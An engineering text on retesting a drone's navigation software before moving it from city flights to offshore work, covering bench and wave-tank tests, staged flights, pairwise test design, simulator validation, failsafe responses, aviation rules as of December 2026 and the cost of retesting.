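In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the drone's real flight computer runs its real software while another computer supplies simulated sensor signals. The test can reveal an overloaded processor, a camera result that arrives too late or a setting left over from the city. Engineers can also send impossible data, such as the latitude of 130 degrees that preceded the loss near Sentosa. The test can't show whether the lidar detects real water, because the lidar signals are simulated.

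A wave tank can test the sensors themselves. If engineers hang the flow sensor from a fixed beam above the tank, its true speed is zero and any other reading is an error. Over waves 2 m long, a sensor that tracks the crests would read about 1.8 m/s. However, an indoor tank has no low sun, long swell or salt. A motion platform can test the timing of touchdown and the rule for abandoning a landing, but not the effect of the ship's airwake.

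On a lake or in a harbour, the whole aircraft flies over water for the first time, with a recovery boat nearby. The team withholds satellite positions from the estimator but still records them, and the pilot can restore them with a switch. The fault caused by reflected clouds is easier to look for here than on the open sea, because flat calm is more common. However, sheltered water can't reproduce a swell, and nearby banks may give the camera fixed features to track that it would not have far from shore.

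Near-shore flights add swell, salt and a moving boat to the test, but the results can look better than they would over open ocean. When the wind blows off the land, waves close to shore stay small even in strong wind. The drone may also be using the mobile network without anyone noticing. The team should therefore switch off the network link and include some days when the wind blows from the sea.

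Offshore flights test the whole job at full distance, including the crew's procedures, and they should begin in mild weather with a good satellite signal. They are also the most expensive tests and the hardest to repeat. When a flight fails, the engineer should try to reproduce the fault at the cheapest earlier stage that can show it, then keep that case as a permanent test for later software versions.

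### Choosing combinations

Testing each condition separately would miss faults that appear only when two or more occur together, but testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Three wind speeds, three kinds of sea, three kinds of light and three states of the satellite signal make 81 combinations. Adding three states for the other sensors (all working, no camera, no height reading) makes 243. At 20 minutes each, a hardware-in-the-loop bench could run them all in 81 hours. At six flights a day from a boat, they would take 41 days, if the right weather came whenever the crew needed it.

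Many software failures occur under only one or two particular conditions, so testers often settle for covering every pair of conditions rather than every combination. Nine tests are enough to cover every pair among the first four conditions.

| Test | Wind | Sea | Light | Satellite signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | Ripples | Overcast | Good |
| 2 | Light | Swell | Low sun | False |
| 3 | Light | Steep waves | Dusk | Jammed |
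| 4 | Moderate | Ripples | Low sun | Jammed |
| 5 | Moderate | Swell | Dusk | Good |
| 6 | Moderate | Steep waves | Overcast | False |
| 7 | Strong | Ripples | Dusk | False |
| 8 | Strong | Swell | Overcast | Jammed |
| 9 | Strong | Steep waves | Low sun | Good |

Each setting appears exactly once with every setting in the other columns. For example, low sun and jamming occur together in test 4. Including the sensor states raises the number of tests from nine to only 11, whereas testing every combination would take 243.

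Some combinations are rare. Steep waves in a light wind, as in test 3, last only briefly after a strong wind drops. If the engineer deletes that test, she also loses five realistic pairs of conditions, such as dusk with jamming. Two replacement tests restore them, one with a light wind and swell and the other with a moderate wind and steep waves, both at dusk with jamming.

The larger weakness is that nine tests cover only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three settings. None of them combines steep waves, low sun and jamming. In those conditions the drone depends on its camera, which sees mostly foam and glitter. The engineer can already tell from the physics that this combination is dangerous, and should add it by hand. Pairwise coverage is useful for finding unexpected interactions, but it is a poor substitute for testing known worst cases.

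The engineer also removes one sensor at a time to find out which ones the drone relies on. If the drone follows the same path over the sea without its camera, it was relying on the satellite receiver. She then removes the satellite signal and checks whether the camera can take over. Each sensor should fail suddenly in one test and gradually in another, because an estimator that rejects a jump of 4 m/s may accept the same error if it grows slowly. She also restores the satellite signal after the position estimate has drifted a long way, to check whether the software rejects the correct position.

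Most countries forbid jamming without special permission. A team can usually get the same information by blocking the satellite data inside the flight computer, or by feeding false signals to the receiver through a cable. Blocking the data does not test how the receiver behaves when jammed, so at least some bench tests should use real radio signals.

After a software update, replay and bench tests can run again overnight. Test flights cost more, so the engineer needs a list of which ones to repeat when each part of the software changes. A change to the flow calculation would require new flights without satellite positioning, while a change to the colour of a warning on the pilot's screen would not. The list can be wrong because parts of the software interact in ways nobody has written down, so flying a short standard set of tests after every update gives some protection.

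### Building and checking a marine simulator

A marine simulator needs a moving surface. A common method adds up many regular waves:

surface height = a₁ cos(k₁x − ω₁t + φ₁) + a₂ cos(k₂x − ω₂t + φ₂) + …

Here x is the position along the direction of travel and t is time. For each wave, a is the amplitude, or half the height from trough to crest, k is the wavenumber, ω is the frequency, and φ is a random starting point. In deep water ω = √(gk), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so long waves overtake short ones as they do at sea. By choosing new values of φ, the software can generate thousands of different seas with the same statistics.

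The significant wave height is about

4 × √((a₁² + a₂² + …) ÷ 2)

Waves with amplitudes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 m combine to give a significant wave height of about 1.7 m, which is sea state 4. But two seas of equal height can affect a flow sensor very differently. Wave crests move at 6.8 m/s if the main waves are 30 m long, and at 13.7 m/s if they are 120 m long. An engineer who wants to reproduce a particular day at sea therefore has to match the wavelengths as well as the sea state.

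A sum of smooth waves never breaks, so the simulator needs a separate model for foam and breaking crests. It also has to compute how the surface reflects the sky and sun, how the waves move the boat, and how the boat disturbs the wind. Sensor models then turn this scene into the readings the drone would receive.

Engineers should check the sensor model and the simulated sea separately before they check a whole flight, since errors in the two can cancel each other out. If the simulated flow sensor reads too low and the simulated waves move too fast, the simulation may give the right drift on one day and the wrong drift on the next. Measurements from a wave tank can be used to test the sensor model, and data from a wave buoy can be used to test the simulated sea.

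To test the simulator on a whole flight, the engineer measures the wind, waves and light, enters them into the simulator and runs it perhaps 200 times with different random waves. She can use the middle 90 percent of the simulated drifts as the predicted range for that flight. If the simulator is right, the real drift should fall within its predicted range on about 18 of 20 flights. If it does so on only 12, the simulator is leaving something out. The range also has to be narrow enough to be useful. A prediction of 0 to 500 m would nearly always be correct but would not help anyone decide whether the drone will stay within 30 m.

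Flights that the team used to adjust the simulator can't serve as an independent check of it. Even an independent check applies only to conditions like those flown. If the simulator closely matches flights over waves 1 m high, that gives some confidence in its results at 1.5 m but very little at 4 m, where crests break and spray reaches the lens.

### Comparing navigation software on a small aircraft

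An operator can use the same test route to compare products. The US Air Force does something similar at its Autonomy Proving Ground. *Autonomy Proving Ground advances with first alternative navigation flight* (King, 2025) describes flights in August 2025 at Duke Field, near Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft, an Osprey MK III, is a 23 kg drone about 2 m long. It carried navigation software from an outside developer for the first time.

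A person controlled the take-off. The drone then flew itself, using the new software for location and guidance. Controllers followed the flight with several cameras and other instruments. The programme works with AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm, and is meant to let small companies show their products without paying for the tests. An AFWERX official called it a "black-box test environment", in which testers can measure each system's performance the same way without knowing how it works inside.

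Testing on a small drone is appealing largely because it costs less than using a large aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How This Tiny Drone Could Help Aircrews Navigate Without GPS*, the Air Force tested a magnetic navigation device the size of a mini fridge on a C-17 transport aircraft in 2023. A C-17 is expensive to fly and much larger than many software tests need. An offshore operator can also afford to lose a cheap drone, so it can test the software in conditions that would be too risky for the drone it plans to use at sea.

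The Air Force has not published position errors or a ranking from the August flights, or disclosed what kind of navigation software the drone carried. The flights are therefore a good example of a test method, but they are not evidence that any product works. King mentions cloudless skies, and the aircraft flew from an airfield on land. Suppose one product matches roads to a map and is accurate to 10 m over land, while another tracks movement over the surface and is accurate to 20 m. The first would have no roads to match over open water, so the ranking could reverse.

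A fair comparison also requires testing every product in similar weather. The simplest way is to test several on one flight, in the same waves and light, with one steering the drone and the others only recording their estimates. These recordings can't show how each product would have steered, so the best candidates still need their own flights. An operator who relies on black-box tests should also ask for internal logs, because a final position error doesn't show whether the camera, the compass or the map caused it.

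### Testing what the drone does when something fails

Drones need an automatic response for when they lose their control link. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for Flirtey's F4.5 delivery drone allow it to fly a safe predetermined route, loiter, land or end the flight. Since landing at once is no longer safe at sea, the engineer has to replace it with several other responses and test each one.

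A drone returning to a boat has to find it after it has moved. At 5 knots the boat travels about 1.5 km in ten minutes, so the test should cut the drone's communication link and then let the boat keep moving. The battery level that triggers a return also has to depend on the wind. If a drone with a 30-minute battery turns back at 30 percent, it has nine minutes left. At an airspeed of 15 m/s, it can fly 8.1 km in still air but only 2.7 km against a 10 m/s headwind.

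Holding position makes sense when the link drops out briefly, and 30 seconds of hovering uses less than 2 percent of the example drone's battery. At Sentosa the software waited only five seconds before the drone began to descend. But holding position requires a satellite signal or another reliable way to measure speed. The engineer should check that the drone leaves this mode if the satellite signal fails during the wait, rather than following the waves.

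Offshore, GPS interference can get worse as a drone climbs, because the drone comes into the line of sight of more distant jammers. A drone 5 m above the water has a line of sight of about 13 km to a controller 2 m above the water, and 19 km to a jammer 10 m above it. Climbing to 50 m extends those distances to about 30 km and 37 km. On land, climbing can have the opposite effect. Answering a comment from a pilots' association, the FAA gave the example of a drone that has GPS interference on the ground and then finds a good signal above the trees. A bench test can reproduce the offshore effect by making the simulated interference stronger as the drone climbs.

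If the drone can't reach a deck, it should ditch in a controlled descent, which is better than falling into the water with an empty battery. It should report its position, keep clear of boats and people, touch down slowly and stop its motors. The operator can test this in a harbour with an old airframe fitted with the same floats and locator beacon as the drone. A reasonable criterion is that the airframe floats upright for 30 minutes and transmits throughout, and that the crew can still read the flight log afterwards.

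Testing should include landings on a vessel, some with the deck blocked and some with the boat turning during the approach. The drone needs enough battery for more than one attempt. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of failing, a drone with battery for two attempts will fail to land on one flight in four.

The engineer also has to decide the order in which the drone tries these responses, because the faults can occur together.

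| Fault | First response | If that doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Control link lost, satellites good | Hold for 30 seconds, then climb | Return along the boat's expected course |
| Satellites lost, control link good | Pilot flies the drone towards the boat | Ditch near the boat |
| Both lost | Fly the last known direction to the boat, allowing for wind | Ditch before the battery is empty |
| Too little battery to reach the boat | Land on the nearest agreed deck | Ditch and report the position |

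Tests should also cover how the drone switches from one response to another. A drone could pass the hold and climb tests separately but restart its 30-second wait every time the link briefly returns, until the battery runs low. False alarms need testing too, because an unnecessary ditching still loses the drone.

The crew's reaction, which came too late at Sentosa, also needs testing. An instructor can trigger faults without warning during bench sessions and measure how long the pilot takes to choose the right command. As a similar safeguard, the Flirtey criteria do not allow tests to require exceptional piloting skill or alertness.

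### What the rules require in December 2026

Aviation rules differ in what they would require when a drone is moved to sea, so an authority may not demand most of these tests.

| Rules | What a move to sea triggers | Who judges | Evidence that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA durability and reliability testing | A design approval that covers the new conditions, if the certificate's limits exclude them | FAA | Flight tests with no serious failure |
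| FAA Part 108 (not yet final on 3 December) | Depends on the final rule and industry standards | Manufacturer tests, FAA accepts | Tests against industry standards |
| European operational risk assessment (SORA) | An updated authorisation, if the change is significant | National aviation authority | From declarations to independent checks, depending on risk |
| EASA guidance on machine learning (not yet binding) | Evidence for the new operating domain | Aviation authority | Data, tests and monitoring in service |
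| US defence directive on autonomous weapons | Possibly a new senior review | Senior defence officials | Verification and realistic trials |

In the United States, a small drone that stays within its pilot's sight needs no airworthiness certificate. The pilot must judge whether it is safe to fly, and moving it from a street to a harbour does not require a formal test. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that, with limited exceptions, people must be able to see the drone throughout the flight. Many offshore inspections take the drone beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), so they need special permission.

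Under its durability and reliability process, the FAA certifies low-risk drones mainly through flight tests. The manufacturer first describes the intended operation, including the weather and the geographic boundaries. That description determines the tests, and the certificate limits the drone to the conditions in which it passed. For the Flirtey drone, the tests had to cover wind, temperature, distance, battery capacity and other conditions, including the worst combinations of these. The manufacturer also had to show that losing GPS or the control link would not make the drone go out of control or leave its permitted area.

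Several rules make this evidence hard to distort. Once an aircraft begins the tests, the manufacturer must report all of its flights. It can't give the aircraft extra maintenance or use ground equipment better than the minimum that customers may use. No serious failures are acceptable, and an emergency landing outside the recovery area counts as one.

The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, objected that a single failure should not automatically force a manufacturer to restart testing if it could find the cause and prove a fix. The FAA kept the rule that test flights must accumulate without such failures, but left the details to a method agreed for each aircraft. The strict rule is easier to defend statistically, because a repaired drone is not quite the same as the one that flew the earlier hours. But it also gives manufacturers a reason to declare a narrow operating environment, and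 if few customers fly offshore, the easiest choice is to exclude the sea.

The criteria also have gaps for offshore work. They define adverse weather as rain, snow and icing, so salt spray would be tested only if the manufacturer listed it as an expected condition. When the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked about emergency recovery systems, it was told that equipment not needed for normal operation does not have to be tested for function, so a certified drone could carry floats that have not been shown to work.

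These criteria apply to one model, and in 2022 the FAA was still developing a procedure for later design changes. The standards organisation ASTM (2020) publishes a common method for such demonstrations. It is unclear whether the FAA will keep this process. The Air Current's *Drone certification is a cautionary tale for eVTOLs* mentions an industry rumour that the FAA was abandoning it. That is weak evidence, but a planned rule called Part 108 would give many drones a different route to approval.

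The Part 108 proposal of August 2025 would allow drones to fly beyond their pilot's sight without traditional airworthiness certificates. Some of these drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (599 kg) including their load. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, manufacturers would test them against industry consensus standards and set their operating limits, and the FAA would have a process for accepting the result. This should make approval faster, but how well the process handles a move to sea would depend on whether the standards cover waves, salt and loss of satellite signals over water.

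The Part 108 rule was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported on 3 December that the final text had been under White House review since 10 July, with a legal deadline of 7 December. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted in July that its contents were not public. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reported that a US Department of Transportation official said in July that the rule would be very close to the proposal. The official's statement is a useful indication, but an operator can't base a test programme on it.

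European countries use the specific operations risk assessment (SORA) for flights that are too risky for the basic rules. The operator rates the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the result determines how much assurance the operator must provide, on a scale from I to VI. The operator needs an updated authorisation if the operation changes significantly, for example by moving from a city to a wind farm.

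The risk assessment for flights over the ocean could well require less evidence than the one for flights over a city. Under version 2.5 of SORA, a drone up to 1 m across and no faster than 25 m/s starts in ground-risk class 6 over a city with 5,000 to 50,000 people per square kilometre, but in class 2 over almost empty water. If the chance of meeting another aircraft is equally low in both places, and the operator takes no measures to reduce the risk, the required assurance level falls from V to II. Strong evidence that the drone is suited to adverse environmental conditions is required at level V but not at level II.

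Requiring less testing where fewer people are at risk is sensible for a method that protects people other than the operator, since a drone that sinks far from anyone harms nobody. The FAA likewise expects fewer test hours for farm work in the countryside than for deliveries in a city. Official permission to fly offshore is therefore weak evidence that the drone will come back.

EASA's work on machine learning focuses more on where a system was tested. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes assurance as evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". It warns that learned systems may be sensitive to changes in their operating context. It suggests that authorities ask what a system should not be used for, whether the tests cover abnormal conditions, and how the operator will detect changes in the data after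 deployment. If the example drone's detector had been approved using street images, it would need new evidence that it works safely at sea.

Most of this is not yet law. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, followed in June 2026 by new draft guidance that adds coverage of reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA still had to respond to public comments on the rules, and that a second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation.

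The domain is also hard to define. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, points out that EASA gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about how a whole system will operate into requirements for its learned part. "Offshore" could mean a calm bay at noon or a breaking sea at dusk. Rules for learned software would also not cover the example drone's hand-written flow calculation, which is more likely than the detector to send the drone off course.

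The US defence directive on autonomy in weapon systems is the most explicit about a changed environment. Its 2023 edition requires realistic testing, and retesting of the software after later changes. A system may need a new review by senior officials if it is meant to operate in an environment so different from the approved one that the difference fundamentally changes the system. The directive does not cover unarmed drones, so it would not apply to an inspection drone even if the Navy owned it.

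### What retesting costs

Suppose the full programme costs $60,000, mostly for boats and crews, and the drone with its instruments costs $40,000. If there is a 40 percent chance that the drone has a fault that did not show up in its city flights but would sink it at sea, and the programme would find three quarters of such faults, it saves $12,000 on average. That is less than the programme costs, so it is not worth running for one drone when nobody is at risk. Replay and bench tests that cost $5,000 and find half of the faults save $8,000 on average, so they are worth doing.

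Whether a test programme is worth its cost depends on the size of the fleet, since one programme covers every drone that shares the software. It depends even more on whether a fault could send the drone into a technician or a helicopter, so an operator shouldn't assume that the most it can lose is the price of the aircraft.

The delay caused by testing can matter more than the cost. If the weather is suitable on one day in three, ten days of flights take a month. A manufacturer that updates its software every month would then release a new version before the operator had finished testing the old one. The operator could stop updating the software for a season, but it would then go without fixes for known faults. EASA raised this concern about the FAA's process, commenting that a large number of test hours would limit changes to the aircraft.

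A gradual start offshore avoids some of the delay. Once the drone has passed the cheaper stages and its fallback tests, it could begin paid work close to the boat, in mild weather and with a good satellite signal. On every flight, it would record how far the flow reading differs from the satellite speed, in waves that no tank can reproduce. The operator could widen the limits as the record grows, but would learn little from these flights about how the whole drone behaves after it loses the satellite signal. Some flights would still have to be scheduled with the signal deliberately withheld.
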